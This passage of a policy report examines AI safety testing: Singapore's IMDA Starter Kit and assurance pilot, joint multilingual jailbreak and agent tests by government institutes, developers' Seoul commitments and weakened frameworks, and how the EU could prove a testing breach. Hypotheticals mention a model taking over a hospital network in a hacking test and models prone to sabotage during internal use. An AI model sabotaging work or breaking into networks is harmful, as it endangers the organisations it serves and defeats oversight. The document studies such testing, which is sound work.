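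In January 2026, IMDA added a framework for AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), it's guidance that organisations deploying agents should limit an agent's risks from the start, make people accountable for it, use technical controls such as testing before deployment, and help users behave responsibly. In a May 2026 answer, MDDI added that organisations shouldn't let an agent take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review.

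AI Verify is older and has two parts. Its testing framework is a checklist based on 11 principles and recommends regular tests for safety, possible harms and bias. Its software toolkit tests conventional AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. For language models, the AI Verify Foundation offers Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for running benchmarks and red-teaming. Moonshot can test a bare model as well as a finished application, so a frontier developer could use it, but no rule requires that.

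The most detailed instructions are in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), where LLM stands for large language model. IMDA wrote it for the last stage before an application goes live, when its filters and other safeguards are already in place. The kit covers five risks:

- false or invented answers
- biased decisions
- undesirable content, such as hate speech
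- leaks of sensitive data
- prompts that trick the application into unsafe behaviour.

A company first chooses the risks that matter for its application and sets a pass mark for each. It then tests the application as a whole, in the way a user would experience it. If the results are disappointing, or the stakes are high, it also tests individual parts, such as the filter or the component that looks up documents. Finally, it compares the results with its pass marks and decides what to fix. IMDA declined to set a universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries.

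For a narrow topic, IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 test prompts, and for a wider one 100 to 200. These small sets can reveal common faults but will usually miss rare ones. The kit states that detecting a fault that occurs in 0.01% of answers, with 99.99% confidence, would take roughly 10,000 prompts. That figure is too low. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in 10,000 prompts is:

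1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63

Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts. A company that followed the lower figure would miss the fault more than a third of the time.

IMDA published the kit in January with several of its recommended benchmarks still in development, including those on Singapore's law and on content harmful in a Singaporean context.

### Testing a model and testing an application

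A general-purpose model is one component of an application, which also has instructions, filters, a source of documents and often a person who checks the output. Each of these can prevent or cause a failure.

Changi General Hospital in Singapore has an application that summarises medical reports and recommends how closely doctors should monitor a patient. For a colonoscopy, leaving out the number of polyps could make an otherwise good summary useless. The testing firm Softserve compared the application's final recommendations with a medical expert's. It also checked whether the model had extracted the right facts from the reports, and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the medical guidelines. These extra checks let testers tell whether a bad recommendation comes from a misread report or from a mistake in applying the guidelines.

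A developer's test for dangerous capabilities would reveal very little about this application, because a model that can't hack anything may still miscount polyps. Even perfect summaries wouldn't show whether the underlying model could help criminals break into the hospital's network, since nobody would ask a summarising tool to do that.

| | EU testing duty | Singapore's Starter Kit |
|---|---|---|
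| What is under test | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | An application built on a language model |
| Who is responsible | The model's developer | The company that builds or deploys the application |
| Typical concern | Help with a large cyberattack | A wrong answer to a customer |
| Penalty for not testing | A fine | None |

Singapore's Starter Kit and the EU's model evaluations overlap when a frontier developer sells its own chatbot. The developer could test the chatbot with the kit, and the kit's tests of filters and jailbreaks would also be useful in the EU. But the kit can't replace the EU's model evaluations, because its five risks don't include biological weapons or loss of control.

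In *Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance*, Galvez (2026) saw Singapore's projects as part of a wider shift in focus from abstract model risks to how AI behaves in use. That focus makes sense for a country where many companies use AI and very few train frontier models, but it leaves others to test the most dangerous capabilities.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

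IMDA and the foundation tried out application testing in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that deploy AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). About half of the participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places.

The 17 applications included an airport chatbot, an anti-money-laundering assistant and a tool for screening job candidates. Twelve were for an organisation's own staff and five for outside users. Most deployers worried about accuracy, compliance with industry rules, or harmful content. All but one of the applications already had users, although seven of those were available only to a limited group, so very little of this testing took place before release.

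Finding good test data was by far the most common problem.

| Difficulty | Applications affected, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Finding or generating relevant test data | 13 |
| Access to the application, or its speed | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy or security limits | 5 |
| Too little information about the application's internal steps | 4 |
| Getting time from subject experts | 4 |
| Getting the same result twice | 3 |

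Public benchmarks rarely suited the application being tested, so testers usually had to build new data for each one. A set of general knowledge questions, for example, doesn't show whether a bank's assistant understands the bank's own policies. At the airport, one firm invented different types of traveller and used AI to write large numbers of questions they might ask.

Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours. The AI Verify Foundation didn't publish prices, and participants reported their computing costs inconsistently, though these don't seem to have been large. In the foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval still complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" of testing for organisations without much expertise or money.

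Most testers used only a few hundred test cases. An application that passed 300 in a row could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 1%, which might be fine for a staff helpdesk but not for medical advice.

IMDA and the foundation didn't ask to see the test results. That probably made companies more willing to join, and it suited a project about methods. But it means outsiders can't learn from the pilot how many of the 17 applications were safe, or whether testing made them safer.

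### The sandbox and the accreditation of testers

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, the pilot's permanent successor, opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. That total seems to include the pilot's 17 applications, since the latest group had 13.

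Some applications in the new group were more sensitive, such as a chatbot that gives emotional support to children, a clinical guide for junior doctors and an AI agent for hiring. A Thai company had its internal chatbot tested in Thai, English and mixtures of the two.

Participants in the pilot had asked for standards that would lead two testers to the same conclusion about the same system. Singapore responded in April 2026 by proposing an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, and in May by announcing a programme to accredit testing firms. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia expects the standard to make results easier to reproduce and compare. *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reported that the accreditation programme would start in the third quarter.

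Accreditation could eventually help ease the EU's shortage of qualified evaluators. But a firm that is good at testing bank chatbots may know nothing about biological weapons, and an EU developer would still have to show that its evaluator met the Code's requirements. The proposed international standard wouldn't have special status under the AI Act unless the EU adopted it.

### Singapore's AI Safety Institute

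In 2024, Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The institute, which IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund, researches test methods and safer model design, and advises on policy. Unlike UK AISI, it has no public record of regularly testing leading models before release.

Access to those models is one obstacle. On 12 June 2026, IMDA signed a memorandum with Microsoft on safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026). The agreement followed concern about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. TechNode Global reported that IMDA, the institute and Microsoft would write a white paper on how governments could get access to frontier models for testing, which suggests that governments may not yet have dependable access.

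The following month, an MP asked about a US order that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. MDDI replied that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access, and that Singapore should be "realistic". It added that most users in Singapore don't need frontier models. This answer is reasonable for business users but less so for a safety institute, which can't test the most capable models without access to them.

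The institute has had more success with models that developers are willing to share. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) describes a regional red-teaming challenge that year in which the institute worked with organisations from countries including Japan, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. Google and AI Singapore, a national research programme, took part as model developers.

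### Getting the same answer in different countries

Singapore has probably influenced frontier testing most through an international network of government institutes, which began work in November 2024. According to IMDA, Singapore became co-lead of the network's testing work. The members have run three joint exercises.

The first, in November 2024, was a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts and on its ability in several languages. The pilot let them study how small differences in method affected the scores.

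Singapore and Japan then led a larger exercise to test whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives* reported that it covered ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, French and Japanese. The institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and by type of harm, so a good result in English did not reliably predict good results in other languages.

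The institutes used both people and a language model to judge the answers, and the language model was more reliable in some languages than in others, which can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Telugu. If the automated judge catches 95% of them in English but only 70% in Telugu, the measured failure rates will be 9.5% and 7%, and the model will wrongly look safer in Telugu. The institutes concluded that testers need translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human graders.

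The third exercise, in 2025, dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led those on cybersecurity. The institutes ran tasks from public benchmarks on both open-weight and closed models. They were mainly looking for problems in the test methods, so the exercise does not rank the models.

Agent tests are harder to standardise because testers have to agree on tools, time limits and the number of attempts as well as the questions. If an agent succeeds on 20% of attempts, as in the hospital example, an institute that allows one attempt will report 20%, while another that allows five and counts any success will report about 67%. Both results are correct, but a government that compared them without reading the method would think they came from two very different models.

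In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits the joint exercises well, since they have produced more knowledge about measurement than conclusions about whether particular models are safe.

The network's methods seem to reach the EU and the UK. The European Commission took part in the language and agent exercises, and UK AISI published guidance for outside evaluators in July that came from the network. The AI Office could use that guidance when it judges whether a developer's tests are state of the art. But neither the AI Act nor any British law requires developers to follow the network's methods.

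### The case for guidance and the reply to it

The Singapore government mainly argues that existing laws already cover many AI risks. In October 2025, MDDI (2025) told Parliament that many risks from AI agents are extensions of familiar ones and that existing rules still apply to them. In its July 2026 answer, it said the need for regulation depends on how people use a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. It also sees guidelines as a way to get feedback from companies, which helps regulators decide what to require later.

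In *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, Kashyap (2026) doubted that existing consumer and data protection laws adequately cover the risk of AI making bad decisions about people. Writing about the region as a whole, Kashyap argued that judging this risk requires evidence from both the supplier and the institution that uses its system. Vietnam, which is in the same region, chose to legislate, and its AI law took effect in March 2026.

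In Parliament, the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked in May what would turn the framework for agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI promised to keep monitoring and adjusting the framework but didn't say what would prompt enforceable standards. In August, another MP, Cai Yinzhou, asked whether the government would move to mandatory requirements, and MDDI referred him to its July answer.

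The government's argument is strongest for harms caused by the company using the AI. If an employer's hiring tool discriminates, a fair employment law can apply to the employer. For criminal misuse of a frontier model, the argument has the same weakness as Britain's reliance on existing regulators.

Immature test methods are a better reason for caution, and the joint exercises support this. A law that fixed a benchmark in 2025 might already be out of date. The EU avoids this problem by requiring state-of-the-art tests without specifying which ones, which shows that a legal duty doesn't have to wait for settled methods. Singapore's plan to learn from voluntary practice also depends on what companies choose to reveal, and in the pilot the government didn't ask for the results.

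### Signs of a change in 2026

The government has left room to legislate, promising in its updated national AI strategy to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". On 17 September, the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI with civil aviation, which relies on hundreds or thousands of standards and regulations. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). She also acknowledged that safeguards for AI would need more research and testing.

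Ten days later, CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had called for common international rules and testing standards. CNA published *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) on 6 October. Because Singapore is studying *uses* of AI, any resulting rules may well bind deployers first and leave model developers' obligations unchanged.

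None of these statements came with a bill or a date. On 4 November, Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the government would work with industry and build on emerging standards for agents, as AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported. When Singapore chairs ASEAN, the association of South-east Asian countries, in 2027, it plans to promote international standards and common tools for testing agents across the region.

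## Whether developers have kept their testing promises

The EU's testing duty became enforceable only in August 2026, but developers have made public promises about testing since 2023. They have kept those promises unevenly. The leading companies test and publish more than the rest, but some safety reports came late or never appeared. Four of the leading companies have also weakened their promise to stop if a model proves too dangerous.

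### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

The text is short. According to the copy in a database of AI policies, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to:

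- assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether the model has crossed them
- hold back any model whose risks it can't keep below those thresholds
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025
- report publicly on how it carries all this out, and explain what part outsiders such as governments play.

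The companies also affirmed a list of good practices that includes external red-teaming and public reports on what models can do. But the text doesn't set a minimum testing time or a deadline for publishing results, and there is no penalty for breaking it. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain what changed and why.

### Who published a framework

Four more companies had joined by the French summit in February 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from early 2025, lists what the 20 signatories had produced.

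| What the company had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (draft) |
| A related document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 20 developers had kept their promise, including ten of the original 16. For some, this took little new work. Anthropic had published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI also had one before the Seoul summit.

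In September 2026, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of these frameworks and still found only twelve developers with one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework from Mistral or Z.ai as of 3 June, almost 16 months after the deadline.

Mistral's case shows how public evidence can mislead. Mistral signed the EU's Code, so it may be giving the AI Office a Framework in private while breaking its Seoul promise to publish one.

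### Access for the British testers

The first dispute was over the access that developers had promised governments at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given UK AISI the agreed pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the government about this a few weeks later, a spokesperson said the new agreements "speak for themselves".

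The Seoul text mentions evaluations by companies' "home governments" and by other bodies those governments consider appropriate. An American company could therefore keep its Seoul promises without sending a model to the UK for testing.

In practice, access improved, and UK AISI tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI later in 2024. But the gap in the wording mattered again in September 2026, when the White House asked both companies to withhold models from the institute. A company that complied arguably broke its understanding with Britain, but it's hard to identify a specific Seoul commitment that it violated.

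### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, describing it as its most capable model yet. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not published a *model card*, a document describing a model and its safety tests. Google had promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish such reports for major new models that went beyond the state of the art.

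Google later published a model card, but added detailed results only on 28 April, in a 17-page document, according to TIME. The tests found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, though not to a dangerous level. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI on 29 August. The lawmakers also objected that Google hadn't disclosed whether UK AISI had tested the model. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and with outside experts, including the testing firms Apollo Research and Dreadnode. This answers the complaint about disclosure, though five months late. It resolves the concern about pre-release testing only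 if the institute received the model before the public did.

The charge of late reporting is fair, but the White House promise supports it better than the Seoul one does. The Seoul commitments require a risk assessment before release but set no deadline for public reporting, so Google could have met them by finishing every test before the launch and publishing the results a month later. The delay meant that outsiders could not check the tests before millions of people were using the model.

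People can also disagree about what counts as a release. Seven developers disclosed the stages of their releases, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Google, for example, described testing a model internally, then sharing it with trusted outsiders, and then opening it to a small share of users. A developer that promises to report "at release" needs to specify which stage it means.

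The EU rules would not have prevented this dispute. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out early enough that Google has until August 2027 to comply. For a new model, the Code sets a tighter deadline for the Model Report than Google's timing with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the report goes to the AI Office, so the public could still have to wait.

### Releases with no safety report

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability limits. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and in August xAI published a final framework without those limits.

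xAI was entitled to revise the draft, which wasn't a firm commitment. But a threshold is ineffective if the company removes it after a model has crossed it. xAI also published no account of this revision or of three others that Zhu examined. It had agreed in Seoul to give its reasons for such changes, and its failure to do so is one of the clearest documented breaches.

xAI's reporting later improved somewhat. It published a card for Grok 4.1, dated November 2025, with results on biology, hacking and deception. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found "gaping holes", including no data on whether the model could automate AI research, and the card didn't assign the model to a risk level.

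Other developers published less. The institute found no mention of tests for dangerous capabilities in the public documents for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Of the three developers, only Mistral signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai, another signatory, told the institute that it had not commissioned any outside testing of GLM-5 before release. That is hard to reconcile with its promise of external red-teaming unless outsiders tested the model afterwards.

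### How long outside testers get

In 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had shortened the time its testers got before a release. Outsiders can't easily check for such a trend, because developers don't routinely publish how long each test took. The best available figures are a snapshot from the Future of Life Institute, which sent companies a survey in April 2026 and combined the answers with the companies' published documents.

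| Developer and model | Longest unbroken access for an outside tester before release | Outside tests finished before broad use inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Between two and three weeks | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Between two and three weeks | Not disclosed |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Not disclosed | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

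No outside tester at OpenAI or Google had unbroken access for the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most tests. This doesn't prove that either company fell short of the Code, because evaluators can do part of the work without access to the model. But an evaluator with two weeks of access would have little time to fix a broken test and rerun it.

The last column matters because a model can pose risks when a company's own staff use it. Outside tests of Muse Spark ended before Meta's staff used the model widely, but OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely when its outside tests ended. If the GPT-5.5 tests had found that the model was prone to sabotage, the warning would have come too late for that first period of internal use.

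According to the survey, OpenAI and Google each have the final say over what their model cards include about outside tests. OpenAI's evaluators also need its approval to publish findings from pre-release tests, though they can test the public model afterwards and publish freely. Both companies pay evaluators and say that payment doesn't depend on the result. Some evaluators decline payment, and OpenAI reported no financial ties with METR or with the American and British government institutes.

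### Promises that changed

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to their danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic changed its pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026.

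Under the Seoul commitments, a company is supposed to hold a model back if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold, with no exception for competition. These revisions therefore seem to conflict with what the companies signed, although they don't prove that any company has released a model it considered intolerably dangerous.

The companies' reasoning has some merit, because the world may be no safer if a careful developer pauses while a careless one carries on. Zhu acknowledges that Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its commitments. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

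Zhu studied such revisions by comparing 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu recorded whether the newer version kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, then checked whether a reader could have learned of any change from the company's own announcement or list of changes.

Of the frameworks' existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments. Counting these as changes lowers the share to 48%, or 230 of about 480 changes.

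Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. In the eight revisions that came with some explanation, readers could not have identified 64% of the changes from the explanation. For about half of those changes, the company mentioned the general kind of change without specifying what it had altered. Readers would have missed 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

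The first version of OpenAI's framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The second kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention this in its list of 12 changes. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research originally gave a doubling of the rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. The new text refers only to "historical rates", though the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

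The way the data were coded makes these numbers somewhat uncertain. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Anthropic's own policies were among the documents. Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no one else coded the data independently. The models often disagreed about whether an announcement had fully or only partly disclosed a change, so the 64% figure is less certain than the finding that many existing commitments became weaker.

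Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five more since February 2026. Frequent revision can be reasonable, because new models create new risks. But an outsider checking whether Anthropic kept its promises first has to work out which version applied on the day of a release.

The EU Code requires companies to include a list of changes with every update to a Framework, explaining how and why they changed it. Zhu argues that this requirement is too vague, because a company can satisfy it by writing that it made its procedures "less prescriptive". Zhu proposes that companies list every changed commitment and whether it became stronger or weaker. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, but it didn't for version 3.0, its largest revision.

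### How researchers have scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked the scores for consistency. A framework could score between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment.

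Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best-scoring company on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best answers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks against thresholds | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
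| Deciding and overseeing | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The second row matters most for testing. Even the best answers combined score only 28%, because hardly any company sets a measurable limit on the risk it will accept. Without one, a company can run a good test and still interpret the result as it likes.

The researchers chose a deliberately demanding standard and expected low scores from a young industry. They note that their criteria resemble parts of the Code, but they didn't match the two, so the median of 18% doesn't show how much of what the EU requires companies do. They scored what companies promise on paper, which could overstate or understate how well a developer tests its models. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the researchers couldn't give it credit because its framework didn't mention the practice. SaferAI had also helped to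 write the framework of G42, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute looked at conduct as well as documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and the survey, which five of the companies answered. No company scored above a C+ overall. In the category for risk assessment, which covers testing:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+
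- Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-
- Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

The reviewers found that none of the nine developers had hired independent experts to check its internal evaluations. None had run a human uplift study on the flagship model the institute examined, although Anthropic had run one on the preceding version, Claude Opus 4.6. Such a study is an option under the Code, so omitting it isn't a breach by itself.

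The overall grades are a weaker guide to testing than the grades for this category because they also depend on matters such as military contracts, whistleblowing policies and whether a company answered the institute's survey. The experts could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute acknowledges that it couldn't verify what companies told it.

Signatories of the Code send full Model Reports to the AI Office but have to publish only summaries, if anything. None of these researchers could see the full reports, so a failing grade could mean that a company tests badly, or that it tests properly and tells only the regulator. Readers can't tell which from public documents. No public study appears to have scored a complete Model Report against the Code.

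### Did conduct change when the law did?

Some companies have published more since the EU duty took effect in August 2025. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card but published a limited one for Grok 4.1. Meta published a long safety report on Muse Spark that described tests by several outside firms. The company also rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's ranking. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced a separate compliance framework that covers EU and Californian law.

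Other evidence suggests the opposite. The number of companies with a published framework stayed the same, and Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. More companies' grades fell than rose between the institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. But both editions came out after the duty began, so comparing them can't show what the duty changed.

Signing the Code doesn't explain the pattern either. Meta refused to sign it and improved, while Mistral signed it and came last of the nine companies. The AI Act binds both companies if their models have systemic risk, so Meta's progress could still be a response to the law, but it could equally have other causes.

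California's law is the most obvious other reason for a developer to publish a safety report promptly in 2026, and its deadline is probably a better explanation than an EU rule that lets the full report stay confidential. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. Because the public can read these documents, the California duty is closer than the EU one to what critics wanted from Google in 2025.

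Even California's effect is hard to detect in the revisions that Zhu studied, and there is no sign in them that companies became more open about their changes. Readers couldn't have identified 60% of the changes in the three explained revisions completed before January 2026, compared with 67% in the five completed afterwards. Zhu draws no conclusion about causes from so few cases.

The models changed as well. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and a company with such a model has good reason to test it thoroughly whatever the law requires. Bad publicity about missing reports may also have made companies more careful to publish them, but competition could have pushed them towards shorter tests and weaker promises. Developers had known since 2024 that the EU duty was coming, so some may have prepared early, which would make the change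 after August 2025 look smaller than the law's real effect.

Late reports are also too rare to show quickly whether the law has made a difference. In a hypothetical example, four of ten major releases had a late report before August 2025, and one of ten did afterwards. Even if the law had no effect and the five late reports fell at random among the 20 releases, a drop at least this large would occur about 15% of the time.

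There is even less evidence for August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June, and the newest framework in Zhu's comparisons is also from June. The events of the autumn don't supply the missing evidence. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to UK AISI, but that followed British arrangements and possibly American pressure. OpenAI announced a faster process for reporting incidents, but only after its agents' activities had become public.

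A better comparison would record the same facts for every major release, including when the tests ended, how long outside testers had access to the model and when the company published its results. It would have to cover both signatories and non-signatories of the Code, and go back well before August 2025. The AI Office is best placed to do this for recent models, because it receives signatories' Model Reports and can demand the missing dates from other companies. It could publish the totals without revealing any company's secrets.

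## Whether test results can prove a breach

The Commission can easily prove a breach of the testing duty when something is missing, such as a notification or access to the model. Penalising a developer for testing badly is much harder, because the Commission would first have to establish what an adequate test would have looked like, and researchers still disagree about that.

| Alleged failure | What the Commission would have to show | Source of the rule |
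|---|---|---|
| No notification | The model met the compute threshold and no notice arrived in time | Act |
| Access refused | A decision requesting access, and a missed time limit | Act |
| No adversarial testing on record | Nothing in the company's documentation | Act |
| No Model Report | The release date, and no report or accepted delay | Code |
| No external evaluator | Nobody appointed, and neither exception applied | Code |
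| Poor elicitation | Better techniques were available and would probably have changed the result | Code, and "state of the art" in the Act |
| Unacceptable risk | The company misapplied its own criteria, or the criteria were indefensible | Code, and the duty to mitigate risk in the Act |

The last column matters because the Commission can fine companies only for breaking the Act, not the Code. If a signatory hired no external evaluator, the Commission could prove this using only the Model Report. It would still have to argue that the omission made the company's risk assessment inadequate under Article 55. That argument should be fairly easy to win, because the company would have lost its accepted way of demonstrating compliance and would need to offer another.

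### The standard of proof

Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation sets a general standard of proof for fines. The regulation sets a low bar for emergency orders, which need only a prima facie finding, but to impose a fine the Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. EU courts would probably follow competition law, where the Commission has to prove the infringement and the company gets the benefit of the doubt. The Commission's rules on access to the file protect confidential documents but don't stop it from using information "necessary to prove an infringement".

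In the hospital example, suppose the company had tested only the public version of its model and the model had refused most of the hacking tasks. The test records would show the refusals, and the Commission could prove negligence without settling any scientific question. If the company had instead used a version without refusals but given it poor hacking tools, the Commission would have to show that better tools existed at the time of the test, since a technique published afterwards can't have been the state of the art.

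Both sides in that dispute could quote the Code's recitals, as published by the European Commission. The company could cite the signatories' recognition that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". The Commission could cite their recognition that the commitments should be read in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Neither passage specifies what set of hacking tools would be adequate.

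"Acceptable" risk is even harder to define, but the Commission can compare what the company did with what its own Framework says. If a company promised to restrict any model with a success rate above 30%, measured one at 40% and released it to everyone, it broke its own rule. The Commission would find it much harder to prove that the company should have set the limit at 10%.

### When a second test gives a higher score

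A worse result when a test is repeated can suggest that the original test was inadequate, but with few attempts the difference may be due to chance. Suppose the Commission's experts ran the hospital test 40 times and the model took over the network in 14 attempts (35%), compared with 8 of 40 (20%) in the company's test. If both teams had tested in exactly the same way, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. If each team had made 400 attempts and found the same rates (140 successes against 80), chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

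But the larger test would prove only that the experts got more out of the model. They might have had better tools, more time or several months of other people's discoveries to draw on. To prove a breach, the Commission would need records of how the company elicited the model's abilities, and evidence of what a competent team could have done at the time.

Sometimes no available test is hard enough to find a model's limits. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's own hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on its capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR couldn't establish the bound. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the test, earlier trends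 and a little extra information from Anthropic.

A regulator would struggle to justify fining a developer for failing to find a limit that specialist evaluators also couldn't find, but it would have a stronger case if the developer had claimed to have found one.

### High scores and harm in the world

In biology, results depend heavily on the kind of test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who used AI models on computer-based problems with novices who had only ordinary internet access. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to be a ratio of odds, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. The exception was a set of long virology questions, on which the two groups did about equally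 well.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. A chatbot seems to help people more with answering questions correctly than with practical work such as keeping cells alive. The contrast isn't simply between a benchmark and a human trial, because both studies measured what people could do with a model's help.

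A developer that cites the trial to argue that high biology scores don't matter much should be careful, because a real effect can still produce a result that isn't significant. Suppose 5% of unaided novices could finish a difficult procedure and AI doubled that to 10%. A trial with about 76 people in each group would detect the difference only about one time in five. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and the participants were novices, so the trial can't rule out that a current model would help a trained biologist.

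The Commission faces the same uncertainty. If it relied on a high benchmark score to claim that a model was dangerous, the company could cite the laboratory trial in its defence. The Commission would have a stronger case if it argued that the company had strong warning signs from its benchmarks and never investigated whether they carried over to practical work. Article 55 requires the company to assess the risk, and a breach of that duty doesn't depend on proof that anyone would have been harmed.

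### One try and many

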